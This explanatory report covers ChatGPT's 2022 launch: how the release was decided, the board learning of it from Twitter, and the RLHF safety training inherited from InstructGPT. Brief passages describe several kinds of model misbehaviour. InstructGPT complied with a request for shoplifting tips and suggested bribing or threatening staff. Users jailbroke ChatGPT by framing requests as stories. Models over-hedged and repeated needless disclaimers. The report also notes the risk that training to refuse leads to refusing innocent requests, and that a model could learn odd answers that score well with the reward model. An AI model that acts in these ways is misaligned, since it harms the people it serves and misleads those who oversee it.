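# Safety preparation and trust-and-safety capacity behind ChatGPT's launch

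## What ChatGPT was at launch

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in conversation. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it free to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI called it a "research preview", meaning an unfinished release that would gather feedback from users. The company had begun in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and still had only about 300 staff. More than a million people tried the chatbot within five days (Kahn, *The inside story of ChatGPT*, 2023). By July 2025, around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025).

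Most of the technology behind ChatGPT existed before the product did. OpenAI had offered closely related models to software developers for more than two years, and much of the chatbot's safeguarding came from that earlier business.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the predictions fit a huge collection of existing text, much of it from the web.

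OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) found that it could do many tasks it had not been specially trained to do. For example, if a user typed a few English sentences with their French translations, then another English sentence, the model would continue the pattern by translating it. GPT-3 could also write news articles that human judges had difficulty distinguishing from articles written by people.

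*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described a mismatch of objectives: OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of a web page, while its customers wanted a model that followed their instructions "helpfully and safely". Web pages contain errors and abuse, and a model that predicts web pages well will reproduce both. To address this, OpenAI further trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and named the resulting models InstructGPT. The raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3.

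OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers on 27 January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research, which aims to get models to do what people intend, to its product. It also acknowledges that the models still made things up and produced biased and toxic text, and that they might have become easier to misuse, because a model that follows instructions well will also follow harmful ones.

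OpenAI made ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 family, which came after GPT-3. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that this model finished training in early 2022, called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, and described nearly the same training method for both. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, describes InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5, but Ouyang and colleagues built it from GPT-3. The accounts probably differ because OpenAI later built other instruction-following models on GPT-3.5 and offered those to developers as well.

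### What was new

The idea for a chat page came from WebGPT, a December 2021 OpenAI tool that could search the internet and write answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, the team liked WebGPT's conversational form, gave GPT-3.5 a similar one, and for a while called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5".

To make the model good at conversation, OpenAI had human trainers write new training dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had recast as conversations, and then had trainers rank alternative replies. The launch post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded when a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that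 Columbus died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

OpenAI itself considered the model hardly more capable than its predecessors. John Schulman, a cofounder, told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Both attributed the change to ease of use, because people could ask follow-up questions and the model was better at inferring what they wanted. This judgement mattered for safety because a company that sees no new capability has less reason to look for new dangers.

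The larger change was in who could use the model and on what terms. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI offered its language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. When OpenAI introduced the API in 2020, it admitted only approved customers, and developers had to pass a review before their applications could go live. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended an application was and who its end users would be. OpenAI considered open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, "especially susceptible to misuse". It listed constraints that could make them safer, such as limits on topic and length, restrictions on who could use them, content filters, active monitoring and a human in the loop. It also committed to cutting off applications whose developers had built in too few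 safeguards.

These conditions loosened over time. By March 2021 developers had built more than 300 applications on GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. That November OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, saying its safeguards had improved, but it still reviewed applications before they went live. Members of the public in supported countries could then register as developers and type prompts into a test page called the Playground, a year before ChatGPT launched. But OpenAI had not marketed any of its earlier models to the public, and a page for developers was unlikely to attract many other people.

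ChatGPT was the kind of open-ended application that OpenAI had been wary of in 2020. The outside developer of a product that OpenAI reviewed might give it a narrow purpose, add a filter, or have someone watch for abuse. ChatGPT was OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI had to do all of this itself for anyone who opened an account.

### Growth and main dates

ChatGPT gained its first million users in five days, which nobody disputes. Its user count at the end of January 2023, two months after launch, is much less certain. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), a Reuters article, reports an estimate of 100 million monthly users from analysts at the bank UBS. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. UBS's estimate for the end of December was 57 million, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s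 or Instagram’s* (2023), a note from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

UBS based its figure on web traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. The Verge gives a much lower number than UBS's, more than 30 million users after two months. Kevin Roose reported the same number in the New York Times in February 2023, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, and added that the site got about five million visits a day. Willison, in his blog note on Roose's column, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought the 30 million figure was much more reliable because Similarweb extrapolates from sources such as browser extensions.

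The gap is too wide to come only from different definitions of a user. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* gives 616 million visits for January, or about 20 million a day, four times the figure Roose's sources gave him. Some of the excess may be people who left after seeing the notice that ChatGPT was at capacity, but that is a guess. The lower figure is better sourced, since it apparently came from people who had seen OpenAI's own numbers. The well-known record of 100 million users in two months rests on the higher, less well-sourced one. The choice matters less for judging whether the safeguards were adequate, because on either count tens of millions of people were now typing into OpenAI's own website, up from tens of thousands of direct customers a year earlier.

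| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default for developers |
| Early 2022 | The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finishes training; work on the chatbot begins |
| August 2022 | OpenAI offers developers a new moderation tool |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early December 2022 | ChatGPT passes one million users, five days after launch |
| January 2023 | UBS estimates 100 million monthly users; Microsoft announces a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
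| Early February 2023 | OpenAI announces a $20 monthly subscription, at first for the United States |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model; a bug shows some ChatGPT users other people's data |
| End of March 2023 | The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, orders a temporary stop, and OpenAI takes ChatGPT offline in Italy |
| End of April 2023 | ChatGPT returns in Italy |

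### Where protection can sit

A company can protect a chatbot's users and other people at many points, from the model's training data to the law that governs the service. The developer can first remove harmful documents from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this produced a model that generated less harmful text but was slightly worse at language modelling. During later tuning, RLHF can teach the model to decline certain requests, provided that the raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

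Leike told Heaven that OpenAI's staff and outside groups red-teamed ChatGPT before its release, deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm to find its faults.

ChatGPT launched with a moderation filter, a separate model that scores text passing through the service for categories such as hate or violence so that the software can flag or block it. OpenAI warned in the launch post that the filter would miss some unsafe content and block some harmless content.

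Usage policies are OpenAI's written rules on what people may use its models for. The November 2021 version prohibited nine categories of content, including hate, harassment, spam, malware and political campaigning. Enforcing the rules falls to trust and safety, the company function that writes rules of use, detects abuse and acts against abusers. When traffic grows, a filter can run on more computers, but a team that investigates accounts and judges doubtful cases has to hire more people, build better tools or leave some cases unreviewed.

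In the first weeks, users got past these defences with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. A model can also respond to an innocent question with a hallucination, a fluent, confident statement that is false or made up, and the user may not notice. Filters for hate and violence don't catch hallucinations, because an invented biography or reference usually contains neither. OpenAI listed hallucination first among the limitations in its launch post.

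Other risks have little to do with what the model writes. ChatGPT is a web service with accounts and stored conversations, and it depends on ordinary software engineering to keep one user's data from another. It also has to comply with data protection law, above all the European Union's GDPR. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and must tell people what it does with it. OpenAI had met a small version of this problem with InstructGPT, which it trained partly on prompts customers typed into the Playground. It showed those customers a recurring notice that it might use their data for training, and it removed personal details from the prompts before training. But people whose names and histories appear in web text had no account and saw no such notice.

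To fix faults that remained after all of this, OpenAI relied on iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems early and in stages, then correcting them based on what use reveals. Earlier in 2022 it had released DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, in this way. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) lists the stages: 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March, 1,000 new users a week from April, a paid test version from June that brought in more than a million, and open access in September with over 1.5 million users. ChatGPT also had early testers, but OpenAI opened it to everyone on the first day of its public release, and it had passed a million users by the fifth.

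## The decision to release a "low-key research preview"

For months before the launch, OpenAI staff doubted that the chatbot was worth releasing. They considered waiting for a better model or selling narrower products, and at one point they shelved the chatbot. In the second half of November 2022 they decided to release it, with about two weeks to prepare, and they expected a small audience.

### The case for waiting

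OpenAI already had a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and cofounder, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* describes an email from that August in which OpenAI gave Waymark, an early customer, private access to the model and encouraged the company to look for new uses.

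ChatGPT looked poor to OpenAI's staff next to GPT-4. Brockman recalled that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only the flaws in the previous one and can't imagine anyone wanting it. He had already said of ChatGPT in a February 2023 Forbes article, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, who worked on ChatGPT as researchers, told The Verge that some colleagues wanted to wait for something more polished because other companies' unfinished chatbots had failed in public. The team also debated a narrower tool for help with meetings, writing or coding, because the model had obvious weaknesses. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman argued for keeping it general. A narrow purpose was also one of the constraints OpenAI had recommended to outside developers in 2020, but the aim then was to protect against misuse.

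According to the Forbes article, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and his colleagues shelved the chatbot that autumn to focus on specialised alternatives. They returned to it in November, after those alternatives failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI.

A few weeks before the launch, the executive team spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the meeting to CNBC in an interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. Altman usually moves quickly from topic to topic, so Lightcap took the long discussion as a sign that the decision was important. OpenAI had few GPUs, the processors that run its models, and saw itself as making tools for developers and businesses. People were unsure whether a public chatbot was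 "the right thing to do or something worth our time". Altman favoured "just trying it", because he thought there was something important and personal about exchanging text with a model.

The phrase "the right thing to do" may have covered safety, but the doubts that Lightcap, Fedus and Kim described in any detail were about quality, computing capacity and business strategy.

### Why November

The participants who spoke to The Verge credited Schulman with the deciding vote. Fedus and Kim said that he and Altman pushed for an early release and thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

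In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao instead attributes OpenAI's hurry to a false rumour that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was about to release a chatbot. The Verge's article partly supports her account, citing a New York Times report that some team members worried about competitors getting to market first.

Brockman gave Stratechery a third reason. He was certain that GPT-4 would change the world, and he wanted OpenAI to have working infrastructure before it arrived in March 2023. Releasing the weaker model first would let engineers practise serving a language model to the public. This view of ChatGPT as a rehearsal may help explain why so few people at OpenAI prepared for it as a major event.

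These accounts are compatible but explain different things. Schulman and Altman's belief in early release explains why they wanted the chatbot out, but not why OpenAI revived a shelved project in November and then gave the team two weeks to finish it. Brockman's reason fits a launch at any time before March. A rumour about a rival explains the hurry, so Hao's version is the most convincing on timing. The people who spoke to The Verge were also describing their own employer's greatest success two years later, and they had some reason to remember principle better than fear of a competitor. Schulman, a cofounder, could still have made the final decision under Hao's account, and the rumour could have been his reason.

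Money is a weaker explanation. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, including the deposition of Mira Murati, who in 2022 was OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships. In her notes from that year, she recorded a $100 million revenue target as the goal that people inside the company cited most. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders needed OpenAI to reach it to justify their next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. But OpenAI pursued the target by expanding its sales team and its business with large companies. A free chatbot that used scarce GPUs would not obviously have helped OpenAI reach it.

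### Two weeks to launch

Schulman made the final decision with about two weeks of November left, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim told The Verge that much of the system already existed but nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities, so the team spent much of the sprint red-teaming it.

OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-4 about six months after finishing its training. The comparison slightly understates ChatGPT's preparation, since developers had been using closely related models for most of the year. The team had two weeks to examine what was new, a general chatbot that anyone could open in a browser.

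The date was also awkward. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, said he would not have wanted to launch just before a holiday week if he had known how big the release would be. He had planned to release the chatbot, go home, and come back after the holiday to see what people wanted from an AI assistant. That plan suited a small experiment, but if the public found serious faults in the first few days, much of the team that could fix them would be away.

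On 30 November OpenAI published a blog post, and Altman announced the chatbot on Twitter. In his thread, he called it "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release".

### How many users OpenAI expected

OpenAI employees guessed how many users ChatGPT would have in a Slack poll. Most of the guesses The Verge reports were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic.

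Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that employees had bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). This may well be the same event as the Slack poll, and the suggestion of a million may be missing because nobody took it seriously enough to bet on it. According to Hao, OpenAI had also provisioned its servers for 100,000 users.

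ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, at least ten times the highest bet and 20 to 100 times what most people in the poll expected. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Brockman told Stratechery that "every single system you can imagine breaking, broke". The login system became a major bottleneck, and engineers had to move more efficient code from the research side into the public service.

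The forecast was a defensible guess at the most likely outcome. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. The ChatGPT team lent its prototype to about 50 friends and family members. Turley emailed them all every day, but Fedus remembered that only about 10 percent, or about five people, used the chatbot daily. Brockman recalled about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay to use it. The two men were probably describing separate groups, but neither group's response suggested that the chatbot would become hugely popular.

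The most recent public release was also discouraging. In mid-November, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and withdrew it after about three days because it wrote convincing but false research. Schulman made his final decision at almost exactly the same time. Kim said the team expected the public to respond to ChatGPT with either "total indifference or active contempt".

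Galactica's reception gave Kim's team reason to expect contempt for ChatGPT, but little reason to think few people would try it. Meta withdrew the Galactica demo because many people quickly looked for its faults and published them. The team knew that ChatGPT shared Galactica's main fault, a tendency to make things up. A hostile reception would also have meant many strangers trying to make ChatGPT fail, and the team did worry about jailbreaks.

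There were signs of demand too. Two of the friends who tested the prototype, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Average usage figures wouldn't reveal such heavy users, though they may matter most for a product that spreads by word of mouth. The audience at Build and most users of OpenAI's existing test page were developers, so their lack of excitement was weak evidence of what everyone else would do with a free chatbot. DALL·E 2 had also passed a million users that year. That took months, and its pictures were easier to share than text, but it meant that a million users was no longer implausible for an OpenAI product.

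The larger mistake was to prepare only for the likely outcome. If OpenAI had staffed and equipped itself for a million users and attracted 20,000, it would have wasted some money and staff time. Instead, it prepared for 100,000 and attracted millions, so far more people tested the safeguards than anyone had planned for. Even a 5 percent chance of attracting millions would have justified some preparation, and the team could have seen this without a better forecast. OpenAI could also have limited sign-ups, as it had done with DALL·E 2 for most of that year, which would have made the forecast matter less.

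In practice, a shortage of computers limited sign-ups instead, regardless of how many accounts OpenAI's staff could watch for abuse. Shortly before the paid subscription launched on 1 February 2023, Altman texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that ChatGPT had six million daily users, which was as many as it could handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The texts are among the documents that GeekWire read. Altman's figure of six million fits the lower estimates of ChatGPT's early audience much better than Similarweb's.

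### "Research preview" inside the company

According to Hao, OpenAI's leaders told staff not to treat ChatGPT as a product launch and called it a "low-key research preview." The phrase became a running joke after the chatbot became popular, and employees had it printed on laptop stickers.

More seriously, the low-key approach limited who knew about the release. Hao and Warzel reported that many employees outside the project, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that the launch had happened. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Some safety staff did work on ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, had an important part in shaping the model's behaviour, and some staff had red-teamed it. But any employees unaware of the launch whose job was to write rules or look for abuse had no chance to prepare for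 it.

The label also relied on users to know that ChatGPT was unfinished and to look out for mistakes. Turley told The Verge two years later that early adopters had been "very comfortable" with its limitations because they double-checked its answers and learned to word their requests to avoid its faults. He added that most people aren't engineers and should be able to rely on it like any other tool, which they could not yet do. OpenAI's launch post warned about false answers. That warning might have been nearly enough for the 10,000 to 50,000 curious people in the staff forecast, but it was much less likely to be enough for the millions who came because a friend had sent them a screenshot.

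The "research preview" label was still honest, since ChatGPT was unfinished and OpenAI wanted to learn from its users. But the company also used the label to judge how much internal notice the release needed, which has little to do with how finished the software is. If anything, an unfinished system that is open to everyone needs more notice than a polished one.

### Who approved it, and who did not know

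OpenAI was unusual in that the board of a non-profit controlled the company that built and sold the models. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but he returned within a week.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, cited ChatGPT's launch as an example of what had gone wrong. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported the remark and her broader charge that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright.

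OpenAI replied through Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quotes him as "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". When PYMNTS asked for comment, OpenAI pointed to the same statement, in which Taylor said an independent review had found that the board did not fire Altman over product safety concerns. His reply concerns the firing and does not contradict what Toner said about Twitter.

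Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, later gave depositions in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the non-profit mission. According to GeekWire, both said they had no advance notice of the release and found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought the episode showed that OpenAI lacked adequate processes for decisions that could affect its mission.

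Altman replied that ChatGPT ran on existing technology and had been released only as a "research preview". In filings that GeekWire read, he said the directors had discussed a chat product for months, but he conceded that he had probably never emailed them about this release.

At the 2026 trial, Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. McCauley again listed ChatGPT among the things Altman had failed to tell the board, Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reported. She described growing doubts about whether the non-profit board was exercising any meaningful oversight of the company, according to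 The Mendocino Voice (2026).

These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. GeekWire also notes that the documents it read were a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. But Altman's admission about the email makes the central fact fairly secure. However, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sat on the board while helping to run the company, and Brockman certainly knew about the launch. The outside directors, whose job was to check the executives, learned of it from Twitter.

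Whether Altman should have told the board is still disputed. Toner complained that OpenAI had no adequate process for such decisions, which is different from accusing him of breaking a rule. Altman could reasonably have thought that a new interface to an older model was routine business, especially if he expected a modest audience. That argument is weaker because executives had spent a whole meeting debating whether to release it at all, which gave them grounds to mention it to the board afterwards. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but the verdict does not settle this question because the case was about the company's move away from its original form.

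OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. The board came up at the trial because of other releases. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on the company's preparations for more advanced AI, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists this among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. Murati said in her video deposition that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety review, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

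Neither episode concerned ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board reviewed the chatbot before its launch. If executives saw ChatGPT as Altman later described it, as existing technology in a research preview, they may have thought there was no new model to review.

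## The safety training inherited from InstructGPT and GPT-3.5

Altman's defence that ChatGPT ran on existing technology was mostly accurate about its safety training, which reused InstructGPT's method and data. The fullest account of the method is the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which includes experiments, instructions to raters and a frank list of failings. Its figures are for models built on GPT-3, not GPT-3.5, so they don't measure ChatGPT. OpenAI noted on release that even the InstructGPT models developers used came from a "slightly different training method" from the paper's. But the paper shows what OpenAI knew about the method's weaknesses months before ChatGPT's launch.

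### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

The training had three steps. In the first, human raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

In the second step, raters compared answers. A model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Answers that raters prefer should get higher numbers. Training reduces a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the rankings. For a single prompt $x$, the loss is:

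$$L_x(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,\,b)} \log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,a) - R_\theta(x,b)\big)$$

In each pair of answers, the rater preferred $a$ to $b$. $R_\theta(x,a)$ is the reward model's score for answer $a$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $N$ is the number of pairs, which ranges from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine. The sign $\sum$ means a sum over all the pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a rater prefers $a$. Training averages this loss over the prompts.

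Suppose a user asks how to shoplift, and a rater ranks a refusal above a list of tips, which gives one pair to compare. If the reward model gives the refusal 0.5 and the tips 1.5, the difference is −1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.27, and the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. If the scores end up reversed, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Had the rater preferred the tips, training would have pushed the scores the other way, so the method can teach a model to refuse or to comply, depending entirely on what the raters choose.

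In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human judgements. The training maximises this objective:

$$J(\phi) = E_{x,\,a}\Big[R_\theta(x,a) - \beta\,\big(\log p_\phi(a\mid x) - \log p_0(a\mid x)\big)\Big] + \gamma\, E_{t}\big[\log p_\phi(t)\big]$$

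The model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p_\phi(a\mid x)$. The starting model, which has learned only from demonstrations, gives that answer with probability $p_0(a\mid x)$. $E$ means an average. The first average runs over the customer prompts and the training model's answers to them, and the last runs over passages $t$ from the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-3. The constants $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$ weight the terms they multiply.

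The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the refusal now scores 1.5 and consists of 50 word fragments, each twice as likely as it was under the starting model. The two logarithms then differ by 50 × log 2, or about 34.7, so the penalty is 0.69 and the net reward is 0.81. Because the reward model only approximates the raters, a model trained without the penalty could learn to give odd answers that score well but that people dislike. In the experiments, both removing the penalty and making it 100 times stronger gave poor results.

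The term with $\gamma$ keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues warned that the term could also make some undesirable behaviour more likely if that text contained it.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), all this took less than 2 percent of the computing used in GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

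### The raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with its researchers on both tasks. For their written replies to sensitive prompts, it looked for an average score of 6 out of 7. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

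The raters were selected more carefully than the term "crowd worker" might suggest, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the group was small and unrepresentative. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three quarters were under 35. At least 96 percent of the data was in English.

Raters agreed about 73 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person rank each prompt's answers, so the data rarely showed where raters would have disagreed. The reward model predicted the choices of raters it had trained on 72 percent of the time, and those of other raters from the same pool 70 percent of the time. Both figures are close to the raters' agreement with each other, but the model still got more than a quarter of individual judgements wrong, and borderline refusals depend on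 such judgements.

### What the InstructGPT experiments found

The clearest gain was in usefulness. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85 percent of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples to help it follow instructions, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

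InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. It made things up in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. However, these tasks are easier to check than open questions about the world, where the model has to supply the facts itself.

The results on toxicity were less reassuring. The researchers gave the models 5,000 sentence openings, many deliberately toxic, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. They tried each opening with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average scores for the largest models; higher scores mean more toxic text.

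| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when told to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues summarised this as about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs, although the average score in their table fell by only 16 percent. With no instruction there was no improvement, and when told to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model trained only on demonstrations did not show this increase, so it came with the later reinforcement learning. The training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which can make it safer or more dangerous depending on the instruction.

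InstructGPT showed no clear improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a mechanic's gender, and measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the two. A score of 1 means no preference. Both models scored about 0.74 on one set of pairs, Winogender, and 0.41 on another, CrowS-Pairs. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.70 and 0.24, which by this measure means more bias. But the measure is crude, because a model that consistently preferred the less stereotyped sentence would also get a low score.

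Sexual or violent content and attacks on protected groups were so rare in responses to ordinary customer prompts that the researchers found no significant difference between the models. The comparison therefore gave OpenAI little evidence about how well the training would work when users were trying to get such content.

### Helpfulness before harmlessness

A rater who sees a harmful request has to decide whether a helpful answer or a harmless one is better. While producing the training data, OpenAI's raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that these two were "what we really care about", but that training for them would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

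Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when the result could be harmful, and they thought this might be its most serious weakness. In one of their examples, the user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced only a list of loosely related questions, while InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of advice that included bribing or threatening an employee.

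OpenAI had a reasonable argument for waiting. It was selling the model to many different businesses, and whether a text does harm depends on where it is used. Toxic text is harmful coming from a customer service bot but useful for training a toxicity detector. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Ouyang and colleagues thought developers should probably be able to configure what a model refuses, and worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent requests.

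The argument was weaker for ChatGPT, a single product whose setting OpenAI controlled. But OpenAI had not solved the problem of getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably. In January 2022 it called this "an important open research problem" and said it would keep reviewing applications, filtering content and monitoring for misuse. In August, three months before ChatGPT's release, it wrote that its current InstructGPT models "don't reliably refuse harmful tasks".

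### What ChatGPT's training added

Besides adding dialogues to the InstructGPT data, OpenAI collected rankings based on trainers' conversations with the model. According to its launch post, OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It repeated the cycle of ranking and reinforcement learning several times. Ranking replies from conversations let trainers judge each reply in the context of everything before it, which matters when a question is harmful only in light of an earlier one.

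The criteria for a good answer also changed. Jan Leike told Heaven that raters still looked for helpful, truthful and nontoxic answers, but that the assistant should now also ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, say that it is an AI system, and not claim an identity or abilities it lacks. When a user asks for something it is not supposed to do, "it has to write a refusal message".

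Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, a Fortune article, describes OpenAI's written guidelines on what ChatGPT should refuse. They were dated July 2022, and OpenAI revised them in December after seeing how the public used ChatGPT. The model was to decline requests for content that promotes hatred or glorifies violence. It had more freedom on political controversies. It could write an argument for using more fossil fuels, but on genocide or terrorist attacks it was to describe the arguments of historical people and movements instead of arguing in its own voice.

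Raters also taught the model habits that OpenAI had not specified. ChatGPT became known for beginning answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Leike said nobody had explicitly put the line in, but raters ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said raters had a list of criteria such as truthfulness, but began to prefer other things they considered good practice, "like not pretending to be something that you're not".

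InstructGPT had a similar problem. It hedged even when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. It was sensible to prefer that ChatGPT admit to being a machine, but the training took this too far. In the launch post, OpenAI listed ChatGPT's constant reminders that it was a language model among the model's faults, and attributed such habits to biases in the training data and excessive optimisation against the reward model.

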